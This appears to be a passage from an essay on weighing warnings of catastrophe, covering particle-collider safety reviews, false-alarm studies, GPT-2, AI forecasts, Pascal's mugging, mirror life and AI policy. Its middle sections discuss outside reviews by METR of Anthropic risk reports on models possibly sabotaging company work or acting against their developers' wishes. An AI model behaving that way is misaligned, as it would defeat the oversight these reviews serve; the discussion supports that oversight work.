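The method's weakness is that its last two inputs are guesses. In the example, lowering the assumed risk of catastrophe if the argument is wrong from one in a thousand to one in a million cuts the overall risk about 500-fold. Ord and colleagues admit that for the LHC "we really have very little idea" what risk to assume if the argument is wrong.

Ord and colleagues partly avoid the problem of guessing both numbers by working backwards from an acceptable number of deaths. Suppose society would accept an expected 1,000 deaths from running the LHC. With 6.5 billion people alive, the chance that the safety argument is wrong, multiplied by the chance of disaster if it is wrong, must then be below about 1.5 in ten million. If the first chance is one in 10,000, the second must be below 0.15 per cent. Anyone who calls the machine safe enough has to defend figures at least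 that low, or accept more deaths. They could not find a plausible combination that needed no further argument, and concluded that the safety report should not be the final assessment.

That conclusion seems too strict for the LHC. If a safety argument turns out to be wrong, the estimate of the risk goes back to what it was before the argument was made. For a collider disaster that estimate was already low, because a dangerous strangelet would need several properties, each of which most physicists doubted. A figure below 0.15 per cent is therefore easy to defend, though it remains a judgement.

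The same reasoning is less comforting for AI. Companies are trying to build systems that can do research without people, and if they succeed, at least one condition for runaway self-improvement will exist. A flawed safety argument about such a system would therefore leave a much larger risk than a flawed argument about strangelets.

Ord and colleagues also apply the method to their own reasoning. If there is a 90 per cent chance that they are wrong and that readers should simply believe the report's estimate of one in a billion, the overall risk is still about one in ten million. To make safety arguments less likely to fail, they recommend that other people repeat the calculations, that scientists look for independent arguments for the same conclusion, and that one team try to demonstrate the danger while another tries to demonstrate safety.

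### Who should judge

The Brookhaven committee fell short of this standard. The laboratory's director chose its four members. Busza led one of the experiments planned for the new collider, and Sandweiss had worked on Brookhaven experiments for years. The members were well qualified, and people who knew less about heavy-ion collisions would probably have written a worse report. But nobody was assigned to argue the other side. Kent did so on his own initiative.

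Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, gives a reason to involve outsiders even when the experts are right about the odds. He imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge, saving five minutes at a 1 per cent risk of killing everyone in the car. The driver may know the odds better than the passengers and would die with them, but the passengers still have a right to refuse. Accepting a risk on behalf of other people requires some kind of authority, which expertise in calculating the risk does not provide.

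In his 2004 book on catastrophic risks, the American federal judge Richard Posner proposed giving that authority to a public body. He suggested that Congress consider a law requiring a federal board to review research projects in certain fields, including work with powerful particle accelerators. The board could forbid a project that posed an undue risk to human survival. It could gain experience that a committee appointed for one machine never gets, but it would have to recruit most of its experts from the fields it was judging.

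#### Courts

Eric Johnson, an American law professor, prefers judges. He points out in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* that US law mostly leaves government agencies to decide whether their own experiments are safe enough. Sovereign immunity blocks most lawsuits against them. One statute that lifts this immunity allows only compensation after the harm, which would be useless if an experiment destroyed the world. The statute also keeps immunity in place for decisions left to an agency's discretion.

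Johnson contrasts this freedom with how agencies treat private companies. Regulators often act when a company's product has a one in a million chance of killing one person. Yet the Department of Energy started RHIC when one of the upper limits on risk in its safety report was as high as one in 10,000. That limit rested on cautious assumptions, so the contrast is less stark than it sounds. Johnson expects agencies to judge such risks badly because they have an interest in going ahead, and because people find it hard to take a danger seriously when it sounds like science fiction. He wants courts to review these decisions without deferring to the agency.

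Johnson (2009) acknowledges in *The Black Hole Case* that judges would struggle too. No lawsuit against the LHC had yet reached a ruling on whether the machine was dangerous. An American court dismissed one in 2008 for lack of jurisdiction, and CERN has legal immunity in Switzerland and France. Even a court with jurisdiction would have no disinterested experts to call, because every physicist who could testify had a stake in either their career or their own survival. Courts usually decide whether to halt an activity by weighing the harms on each side, but this method also fails when one of the harms is the loss of the planet.

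Johnson suggests that judges examine how the safety argument was made instead of trying to settle the physics. A court could ask whether the underlying theory might be defective, whether the work was careful, whether the scientists were too ready to believe one another, and whether anyone's interests influenced the result. These questions help a judge estimate, without repeating the calculation, how likely the argument is to be wrong. They cannot show whether it is wrong, since a biased committee can be right.

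Private AI companies do not have sovereign immunity, so courts could more easily hear a case against them than one against Brookhaven or CERN. A court would still need someone who understood the evidence and had access to it.

### Anthropic and its reviewers

METR has played this role for Anthropic several times. In 2025 it reviewed the company's report on the risk that its models might sabotage its work. METR read both the full and redacted drafts, asked for more private evidence, and revised its review several times as Anthropic revised the report.

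In May 2026 METR published a more critical review. Anthropic had argued in its February risk report that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. It said that the staff survey was weak and that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating all of it, and that this speed-up could itself contribute to a catastrophe. METR wrote that if it relied only on the evidence in the report, it would probably disagree with the conclusion.

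But METR agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests after the model's release, and the lack of any public report of the model automating an important field, suggested that the model was not capable enough. In the terms of Ord and colleagues, the argument had failed, but independent evidence still indicated that the risk was small. The review shows that a company can publish a poor argument for a correct conclusion, and that an outside reviewer can find the gaps. It is not evidence that Opus 4.6 was dangerous.

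The published report also left out much of the evidence it relied on. According to an updated version of the review, this included Anthropic's internal tests of research ability and its monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR had seen some of this evidence in other work but did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

#### Who controls the review

METR's independence has varied with the terms of each review. In October 2026, it published a review on the risk of models acting against their developers' wishes. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed no conclusions while Anthropic was reviewing the draft. They describe their work as relatively lightweight and based only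 on the company's internal report.

A company's veto over publication can matter even if the company never uses it, because reviewers may soften their criticism to get it published. There is no sign that Anthropic has suppressed a review, but readers see only the reviews a company has allowed, and these are weaker evidence than reviews that could be published without its permission.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, could also ask for an outside review of the August risk report. It had not done so when Mowshowitz discussed the report in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

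Access to private evidence can still change what the public learns. According to Brinsa, METR read the private version of Anthropic's August report and suggested that "roughly two" would have been a more informative public description of the research speed-up than "less than two". In its review of the report, METR also thought that the models posed little risk of catastrophe but might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

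### The redacted evidence

METR had far more access than in the earlier reviews when it estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most persuasive. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Mowshowitz notes that the redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks, which readers would need to judge METR's view that nothing obvious would stop further acceleration.

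The reason is plausible, because details of how a company sped up its research could help rivals do the same, and that might be harmful if rapid acceleration is dangerous. The redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial advantage, so outsiders cannot tell how much each motive contributed.

METR did negotiate the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. But METR adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together. Other experts might have found the same evidence more or less reassuring.

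The physicists' safety arguments were much easier for outsiders to check. Brookhaven's committee was less independent of the laboratory than METR is of Anthropic, but it published its assumptions and formulas, which let Kent find the mismatch between its figures and its reassuring phrases. Nobody outside can check METR's assessment in the same way. Having a second team with the same access repeat the work would meet at least one of Ord and colleagues' recommendations, and the data could stay private.

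Politicians have begun to ask for the evidence. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic. In Britain, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked the company for the full report in November. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused on 4 December in a letter, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). She called METR's findings serious and accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work".

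Byrne (2026), in a reply with the same title, accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercial secrets, but said Anthropic could still show them to a parliamentary committee in confidence. He asked for a copy by 11 December. If Anthropic agrees, the committee will still need technical advisers who can interpret the data and do not work for a rival company.

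## How often warnings prove false, and how often doubters are wrong

People who can't check the evidence behind a warning often judge it by how earlier ones turned out. Doubters remember scares that came to nothing, and campaigners remember dangers that officials ignored. A few researchers have tried to count both kinds of case.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

In a 2013 chapter for the European Environment Agency, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner looked for cases in which governments had acted against a danger that did not exist. The agency's previous volume had covered only real dangers that governments had missed. Its editors had invited industry representatives to send in examples of needless precaution, but no suitable ones emerged.

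Hansen and Tickner searched the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. Most came from a handful of works, including lists of supposedly unfounded health scares.

They counted a case as a false alarm only if a regulator had imposed some measure, such as a ban or a warning label, and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67 per cent or more) that the suspected risk was absent. Four of the 88 cases met both conditions.

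| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Damage to the ozone layer |
| The evidence is uncertain or disputed | 32 | BSE and variant CJD |
| No regulator acted | 11 | The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Precaution against one risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

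Some of these verdicts are odd. BSE is listed as unsettled, though it had killed more than 170 people in Britain by 2013. The MMR scare was plainly false and frightened many parents, but it doesn't count because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine.

#### The four that passed

In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with a new strain of flu that resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and one of them died. As far as scientists knew, every new strain had led to a major epidemic, and two theories about flu cycles also suggested that one was due. A government adviser proposed making a vaccine and storing it until the virus reappeared, but his committee never properly discussed the idea. President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country.

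The predicted pandemic never came, but about 40 million Americans had received the vaccine by the time officials suspended the programme over reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. The syndrome struck one in every 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million others.

Another of the four involved a disease that spreads. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn because it expected a blight to return and destroy much of the harvest. The blight returned but caused far less damage than the year before, probably because the weather had changed. In both cases the disease existed and could spread, but the experts were wrong about how far.

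The other two false alarms concerned food. American regulators required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin because it caused bladder cancer in rats, but the mechanism does not appear to operate in people. After some animals that ate irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring, regulators also stopped approving it for almost twenty years. Later reviews found it safe for consumers.

Hansen and Tickner think most of these decisions were reasonable given what people knew at the time.

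#### How much the definition matters

The share of false alarms depends heavily on which of the 88 cases go into the calculation:

| Cases counted | False alarms | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All 88 | 4 of 88 | 5% |
| Only the real risks and the false alarms | 4 of 32 | 13% |
| The same, plus unregulated alarms, all treated as false | 15 of 43 | 35% |
| The same, plus unsettled cases, all treated as false | 47 of 75 | 63% |

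The last two rows are deliberately harsh, since some unregulated alarms were justified, including one about the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that caused serious infections.

None of these figures is a base rate for warnings in general. The 88 cases are on the list because somebody had called them false alarms, so false alarms should be unusually common among them. Finding so few false alarms is good evidence that the critics' lists were unreliable. Hansen and Tickner also conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with misses, but that doesn't follow because they never counted the misses.

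The verdicts are also open to dispute. *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) first published the count. In *Regulatory False Positives* (2007), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox objected that they had called some risks real without any demonstrated harm, treating regulators' deliberately pessimistic assumptions as true values and ambiguous statistical associations as proven causes. If he is right, they required stronger evidence to call a case a false alarm than to call it a real risk. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases differently, and they published the full list so that others could try.

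### A study that found more

Allan Mazur of Syracuse University used a fairer sample. An earlier researcher had compiled a list of public controversies about technology between 1948 and 1971, and Mazur judged 31 of them with decades of hindsight. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of his book, he found 18 of the warnings valid and 13 false, or 42 per cent false. Even if the 31 were a random sample, the actual share of false warnings could be anywhere from about 26 to 59 per cent.

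The gap between the two studies exists partly because Mazur did not require a regulator to have acted. The studies also classify some cases differently. The review describes the 1959 scare over weedkiller on cranberries as a false alarm, while Hansen and Tickner class it as unsettled.

Mazur also looked for early signs that distinguish true warnings from false ones. Warnings were more often true when they came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution, rather than from a government agency or campaign group, and when they did not appear amid news of other health threats. The amount of press coverage made no difference. These signs would have misled people about Rachel Carson's warning against the pesticide DDT, which the review treats as perhaps the most important case for the environmental movement. Carson wrote as a journalist and citizen, and other health scares were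 fresh in the public's memory.

Mazur's signs fit BSE and polywater fairly well, since pathologists found BSE through routine work, while Donahoe's letter reported no experiment of his own.

Environmental hazards are still a poor guide to exotic ones. Most cases in both studies involve a product people already used or a pollutant they already breathed or ate. The substance existed, and many chemicals are harmful at some dose, so the dispute was usually about how much harm the actual dose did. With strangelets, several other claims must be true before the dose matters. Exotic warnings may therefore be false much more often than 42 per cent of the time. But exotic hazards, unlike chemicals, could multiply, so ignoring the few true warnings could do far more harm.

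### What drops out of the record

Any count of warnings leaves out those that nobody remembers. The 1978 review of the Berkeley accelerator was almost forgotten, and many other false alarms must have disappeared. Ignored warnings that came true are much easier to find, because people search for them after a disaster.

The opposite bias arises when precaution works. The ozone layer is on the list of 88 because one book dismissed the danger in 1994, after governments had already agreed to phase out the chemicals responsible. Nitrites are also on the list, although meat companies responded to that warning by cutting the amount left in cured meat by four-fifths.

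Suppose that experts issue 100 well-known warnings, of which 50 are true, and that precautions prevent 40 of the 50 disasters. Someone who counts disasters will see ten and conclude that 90 per cent of the warnings were false, although only 50 per cent were. If there were also 100 forgotten warnings, all false, the true figure would rise to 75 per cent, but the visible record would stay the same. Without knowing how many warnings were forgotten and how many disasters precautions prevented, nobody can tell whether the apparent share of false warnings is too high or too low.

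### The year 2000 problem

Many twentieth-century computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they might read "00" as 1900. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars finding and fixing the fault. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and people have argued ever since whether the work prevented a disaster or was largely wasted.

The best argument that Y2K spending was wasted is that countries such as Italy and Russia prepared much less than the United States and Britain, yet had few serious failures. But they benefited from repairs that software suppliers had made for customers everywhere, and some depended less on computers. The comparison therefore suggests that the last part of the spending achieved little, but it is much weaker evidence about the first part.

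The fault itself was real. Engineers could test for it by setting a computer's clock forward, and some errors got through despite all the work. In Sheffield, England, a program miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received wrong results from a screening test for Down's syndrome.

For the most frightening predictions to come true, failures caused by faulty dates would have had to spread from one system to others, such as power grids, banks and food supplies, faster than people could repair them. This self-propagation was the part of the warning with the least evidence. It is quite possible that the bug justified a large repair programme and that the predictions of collapse were still wrong.

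### GPT-2

The best-known alleged false alarm in AI concerns GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) explains that the company was withholding the full model because people might use it to write misleading news, impersonate others, or mass-produce spam and abuse. OpenAI released a much smaller version instead. It called this an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model.

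OpenAI's announcement did not call GPT-2 "too dangerous to release". The Gradient's *OpenAI*, an essay urging the company to publish the model, links that phrase to the press coverage. Other critics objected to how OpenAI had presented the danger. EFF, a digital rights group, warned about the risks of hinting at dangers without backing them up, and the head of another AI laboratory told MIT Technology Review that he doubted "all the fanfare was warranted".

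OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. By then it had evidence on several of its original concerns:

- Readers found the text fairly convincing. They gave the full model's output a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, but the next largest version, already public, scored 6.72.
- Researchers at the Middlebury Institute, a graduate school in California, showed that extra training could make the model produce propaganda for four extremist ideologies.
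- OpenAI's own detector caught about 95 per cent of the full model's text, which OpenAI considered too low to rely on alone.
- The company found no strong evidence that anyone had misused the model.

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI monitored public forums for misuse of its language model. It found some people discussing misuse, but they had little technical skill and lost interest by May. Monitoring forums could not reveal what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing. The result is also harder to interpret because OpenAI released the model in stages, and nobody could misuse the full version before they had it. But students had already published a similar model, so withholding the original probably prevented little.

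OpenAI was right that models like GPT-2 could produce persuasive text and propaganda. It had no good evidence that GPT-2 itself would cause serious harm in 2019, and none appeared during the nine months before the full release. The episode would not count as a false alarm by Hansen and Tickner's definition, because no regulator acted. In the ordinary sense, it was a mild false alarm about GPT-2, though the underlying concern about later models was reasonable.

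The delay left researchers without the largest version for nine months, but several other laboratories then tried cautious releases of their own. CSET credits the decision with starting a debate about what AI researchers should publish.

*GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes an essay in which Jack Clark, who worked on the release and later joined Anthropic, drew a more critical lesson. Clark thinks that well-informed predictions of harm tend to come true eventually, but that people are bad at judging the timing, scale and severity of the harm. He warns against using such predictions to justify giving governments new powers, because governments rarely give powers back. He still supports OpenAI's original proposal that governments monitor AI progress more systematically.

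### Forecasts of AI progress

Doubters can be wrong about AI too. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting political events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as what they predicted would happen within six months typically took six to 18 months.

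| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80 per cent of the time, by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
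| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| When AI will solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics | About 2054 (median AI researcher) | 2026 |

Todd's two forecasts in the table were higher than most people's. He says he erred partly because he was unsure whether a recent speed-up would last, so he guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. Early in a steady trend, a rise from 2 to 4 per cent can represent as much progress as a later rise from 10 to 20 per cent.

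One fast trend in AI could have caused all these misses, so they are weaker evidence of a general bias than the same number of independent misses would be. Epoch AI also found that forecasters did better in a survey about 2025. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 per cent and the result was 40.7, although they were 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skill. That FrontierMath forecast was higher than Todd's for the following year, so the choice of forecasters evidently matters a great deal.

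Forecasters did not underestimate everything, since most correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. Events have moved only 70 to 90 per cent as fast as in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very rapid progress. Todd's scoring is a good reason to distrust anyone who dismisses AI warnings as routine hype. It is not evidence that AI self-improvement will accelerate out of control, because none of the forecasts he scored was about that.

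### Whether false alarms wear out trust

Tornado warnings provide some of the better evidence on the effects of false alarms, because a single agency issues them and the weather soon shows whether each was right. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. They found that a tornado could be expected to kill between 12 and 29 per cent more people in places where the share of false warnings was one standard deviation higher. Those places might differ in other ways, but the result is what one would expect if people had stopped taking shelter.

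False alarms do not always make people dismiss later warnings. The geographers Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter studied coastal residents whom officials had told to leave before two hurricanes in 1996. An unnecessary evacuation for the first storm had little influence on who left for the second. Americans took Carson's warning about DDT seriously only a few years after the cranberry scare, perhaps because they also remembered thalidomide, a drug that really had caused birth defects.

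A false alarm can also damage trust in something harmless. Vaccination rates in Britain fell after the MMR scare, and shoppers kept avoiding irradiated food after scientists had judged it safe.

How strongly any of this applies to AI is unclear. People hear about AI risks from companies, academics and campaigners who disagree with one another, so one group's mistake might discredit all of them or none. Many of the warnings also concern events years away, so the public cannot yet check them as it can a tornado warning. Vague warnings with no date may damage trust the most, because nobody can ever confirm them.

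### What each error costs

Mazur writes that acting on a false warning can waste money, frighten people needlessly, damage regulators' credibility and weaken the response to the next danger. Ignoring a true warning can cause harms that correspond to most of these.

| Cost | Acting on a false warning | Ignoring a true warning |
|---|---|---|
| Wasted effort | The swine flu programme cost over $100 million, and the lawsuits probably cost about as much again | Britain destroyed millions of cattle, most of them with no sign of BSE |
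| Lost credibility | The press accused American health officials of incompetence | British ministers had spent years calling beef safe |
| Lost benefits | Fewer people could buy irradiated food, which carries fewer germs | British farmers lost their export markets |
| Lost time to prepare | Swine flu took resources away from other health risks | Human exposure to BSE had reached its peak by the time Britain banned cattle offal from food |

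Some of these losses are hard to measure. One estimate put the savings from irradiating a tenth of American poultry at up to $50 million a year, but better hygiene might have prevented the same illnesses. False alarms can also have benefits. The swine flu programme led to a national disease-tracking system and new research on Guillain-Barré syndrome.

Lost time is especially hard to recover. A government that started planning in late 2024 and trusted the median AI researcher's forecast about difficult mathematics would have expected about thirty years to prepare, when it had less than two.

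## How much evidence should trigger action

The simplest rule for deciding whether to act on a warning compares what a precaution costs with the harm it should prevent. Let *p* be the probability of the disaster, *L* the loss if it happens, *e* the share of the risk that the precaution removes, and *C* its cost. The precaution is worth taking when

*p* × *L* × *e* > *C*

The probability must therefore be above *C*/(*L* × *e*). The table applies this to some invented precautions against an AI disaster.

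| Precaution | Cost | Loss in a disaster | Risk removed | Worth taking if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audit of one company | $20 million | $1 trillion | 10% | 0.02% |
| Six-month pause by every company | $50 billion | $1 trillion | 50% | 10% |
| The same pause, with a far larger loss | $50 billion | $10,000 trillion | 50% | 0.001% |
| Six-month pause by one company | $10 billion | $1 trillion | 0.5% | never |

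The cheap precaution is justified at a probability 500 times lower than the costly one against the same danger. In the last row, the required probability is 200 per cent, so no evidence about the danger could justify the pause. A pause might even increase the risk if it gave the lead to a more careless rival.

### Believing, investigating and stopping

Someone who gave the $1 trillion disaster a 2 per cent chance would not expect it to happen. According to the table, they should still pay for the audit but should not yet ask every company to pause.

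They should also pay for research. If the danger is real, a pause by every company would save $500 billion at a cost of $50 billion, a net gain of $450 billion. A perfect test would have a 2 per cent chance of revealing the danger, so the test is worth up to $9 billion. An imperfect test is worth less, and worth nothing if the result comes too late or if no result would change anyone's mind.

People often confuse the evidence needed to believe in a danger with the evidence needed to act on it. Donahoe had enough evidence to ask chemists to seal up their polywater, which would have required almost no effort or expense, but he wrote as though he had enough to believe in the danger. British ministers made the opposite mistake with BSE. They used the Southwood working party's judgement to reassure the public, although it was also compatible with keeping cattle brains out of food.

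### Inductive risk

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that even belief depends partly on how serious an error would be. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner thought we should demand much more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had needed to be that they would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

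Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept anything, since they can report a probability and let other people decide what to do. Rudner had already answered this objection by arguing that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted that the evidence supports that figure.

Heather Douglas strengthened Rudner's case in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) by looking at choices scientists make long before they calculate a probability. Three groups of pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers to find out whether dioxin causes cancer, and they counted different numbers of tumours. The pathologists had to classify borderline cases, and a tendency to call them harmless would lead to more missed cancers but fewer false alarms.

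Measurements of AI involve similar choices. Estimates of how much Anthropic's progress has sped up depend heavily on how analysts fit the data, and a reader who sees only one figure cannot tell which error the analysts were more worried about making. Douglas argues that values can affect how much evidence is enough, but that they are never evidence themselves.

### The precautionary principle

In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments adopted a well-known version of the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. This principle is modest, and it fits the decision rule, which does not require certainty either.

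Stronger versions of the precautionary principle forbid an activity until its supporters prove it safe. Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that such a principle forbids everything, including precautions, which carry risks of their own. For example, regulators who kept irradiated food off the market exposed people to more germs. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others, such as the risk of missing out on a benefit they have never had.

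His criticism refutes the strong principle as a general rule, but he still supports extra caution against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, provided that people also count the costs and dangers of that caution. This proviso matters for AI because a delay could postpone medical discoveries or leave the technology to less careful developers. The proviso doesn't settle which of those dangers is larger.

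### Pascal's mugging

The decision rule has a serious flaw when the imagined loss has no upper limit. Yudkowsky named the problem "Pascal's mugging" in 2007, and Bostrom retold it in a 2009 paper of that title. An unarmed mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life in return. If Pascal sees a one in a quadrillion chance that the mugger can deliver, he would still gain 1,000 happy days on average, so under the rule he should hand over the wallet. If he lowers the probability, the mugger can raise the offer to compensate.

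Anyone can do the same with a warning, just by describing a large enough catastrophe and insisting that its probability cannot be exactly zero. Philosophers and forecasters have proposed several remedies.

One option is to ignore any probability below some limit, such as one in a million. This works only if someone first decides which risks to add together, and people can get around the limit by dividing a large risk into small ones. If 1,000 laboratories each ran an experiment with a one in two million chance of disaster, each could ignore its own risk, but together they would run a risk of one in 2,000.

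Another remedy is to cap the loss. If only the eight billion people now alive count, a one in a trillion chance of extinction means an average of 0.008 deaths, which would justify very little. If a billion people could live on Earth at any time for the next billion years, and each lived for a century, there would be 10¹⁶ future lives, and the same probability would mean an average of 10,000 deaths. A cap prevents Pascal's mugging, but choosing one requires deciding how much future people matter, and many people would not want to settle that question just to avoid a paradox.

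Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested a statistical remedy in *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally* (2011). He treats an estimate as a noisy measurement and combines it with what is already known about similar actions. Suppose most precautions do between one unit of harm and one unit of good, and someone claims that a new one does 1,000 units of good, with an error of about 1,000. If both the usual effects and the errors follow bell curves, the best estimate is about 0.001 units. A claim of a million units with an error of a million would give an even smaller estimate. This works well against the mugger, whose offers grow without any new evidence. But a bell curve gives enormous effects almost no probability, so the method could lead us to dismiss a genuine warning about an unprecedented disaster.

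The most useful reply to Pascal's mugging may be that Pascal has no more reason to think that handing over his wallet will earn him the reward than that keeping it will, so the two imaginary possibilities cancel out. They stop cancelling once there is evidence for a particular mechanism. Physicists could describe how a negatively charged strangelet would grow, so the fear was worth investigating even though the probability was tiny.

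Most warnings about AI don't depend, as Pascal's mugging does, on multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly severe loss of control. That estimate may be badly wrong, but 5 per cent is far too large to dismiss as a negligible risk.

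### Mirror life

Many molecules in living things can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves. Natural proteins consist of left-handed amino acids, and natural DNA contains right-handed sugars. Chemists can already make mirror-image versions of some of these molecules, but nobody has made a mirror bacterium, which would consist entirely of mirror-image molecules.

In December 2024, Katarzyna Adamala and 37 other scientists argued in *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life*, published in *Science* with a technical report of about 300 pages, that nobody should. Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had herself been working towards a mirror cell. The argument has several steps:

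1. Immune systems recognise and break down microbes using molecules that fit the natural forms, so a mirror bacterium might escape many of the defences of people, animals and plants.
2. The viruses that infect natural bacteria could not reproduce in a mirror bacterium, and many predators might be unable to digest it.
3. It could still feed, because some nutrients, such as glycerol, have no left-handed or right-handed form.
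4. It could therefore spread widely outside the laboratory, and people might have no means of removing it.

The scientists thought building a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away. They recommended that nobody try to build one or fund the work unless compelling evidence showed that mirror life would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They did not ask chemists to stop making mirror molecules, which could become useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

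Critics question both the danger and the remedy. Most sugars and amino acids in nature would have the wrong form for a mirror bacterium, so it might grow too slowly to compete. Ting Zhu, a Chinese biochemist who makes mirror-image enzymes, has argued that a complete mirror organism is very far off and that fear of it should not hold back useful research on mirror-image molecules. But some of that research, such as making a mirror ribosome (the structure that assembles proteins) to help mass-produce drugs, would also bring a mirror cell much closer.

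The growth objection is reasonable but hard to test safely. Natural history also provides little reassurance, because mirror cells may never have existed. Evolution has no obvious way to turn a natural cell into its mirror image one step at a time. Collisions like those in particle colliders, by contrast, have occurred naturally many times.

In 2025 a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells. In 2026 restraint was still largely voluntary, and scientists still disagreed about how far research toward a mirror cell should go. The case for not building one is strong despite the uncertainty, because few people would lose anything. No company depends on mirror bacteria, and chemists can get most of the expected benefits from mirror molecules alone. More people would have something to lose if an industry grew up around mirror bacteria, as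 one already has around AI.

### What to do about AI before there is proof

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that nobody should base AI policy on estimates of *p*. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider three ways to estimate it. Past cases do not help because none is similar enough, and no theory of AI lets anyone calculate the risk as astronomers do for asteroid impacts. That leaves personal judgement, which they regard as a feeling expressed as a number. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent, and months of discussion hardly brought the two groups' estimates closer.

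A government that rejects the risk estimates still has to choose a policy. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend preferring policies that would help across a wide range of estimates, even if the risk is negligible. This favours measures like the audit over those like the pause. The advice is good as long as modest measures are enough, but it provides no way to decide when they are not.

In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025), Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argue that governments should base policy on evidence and make companies produce more of it. They recommend that companies disclose more about their safety practices, that outside researchers get legal protection when they test models, and that governments monitor harm after models are released. Bommasani and several of his co-authors had also proposed agreeing in advance which evidence should lead to which policy.

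Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell warn in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that a demand for evidence can become an excuse for delay, as it did for tobacco companies. AI companies control much of the relevant data, so requiring strong evidence before regulation gives them a reason not to look for it. The paper mostly proposes ways to get evidence, such as registering powerful models, documenting them and letting outsiders inspect them.

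The two groups therefore agree on much of what governments should do first, but they differ over what should happen if the evidence stays poor. Casper and colleagues are right that a lack of evidence means little when those who could provide it benefit from the lack. That is a reason to demand the data, but it does not show what the data will contain.

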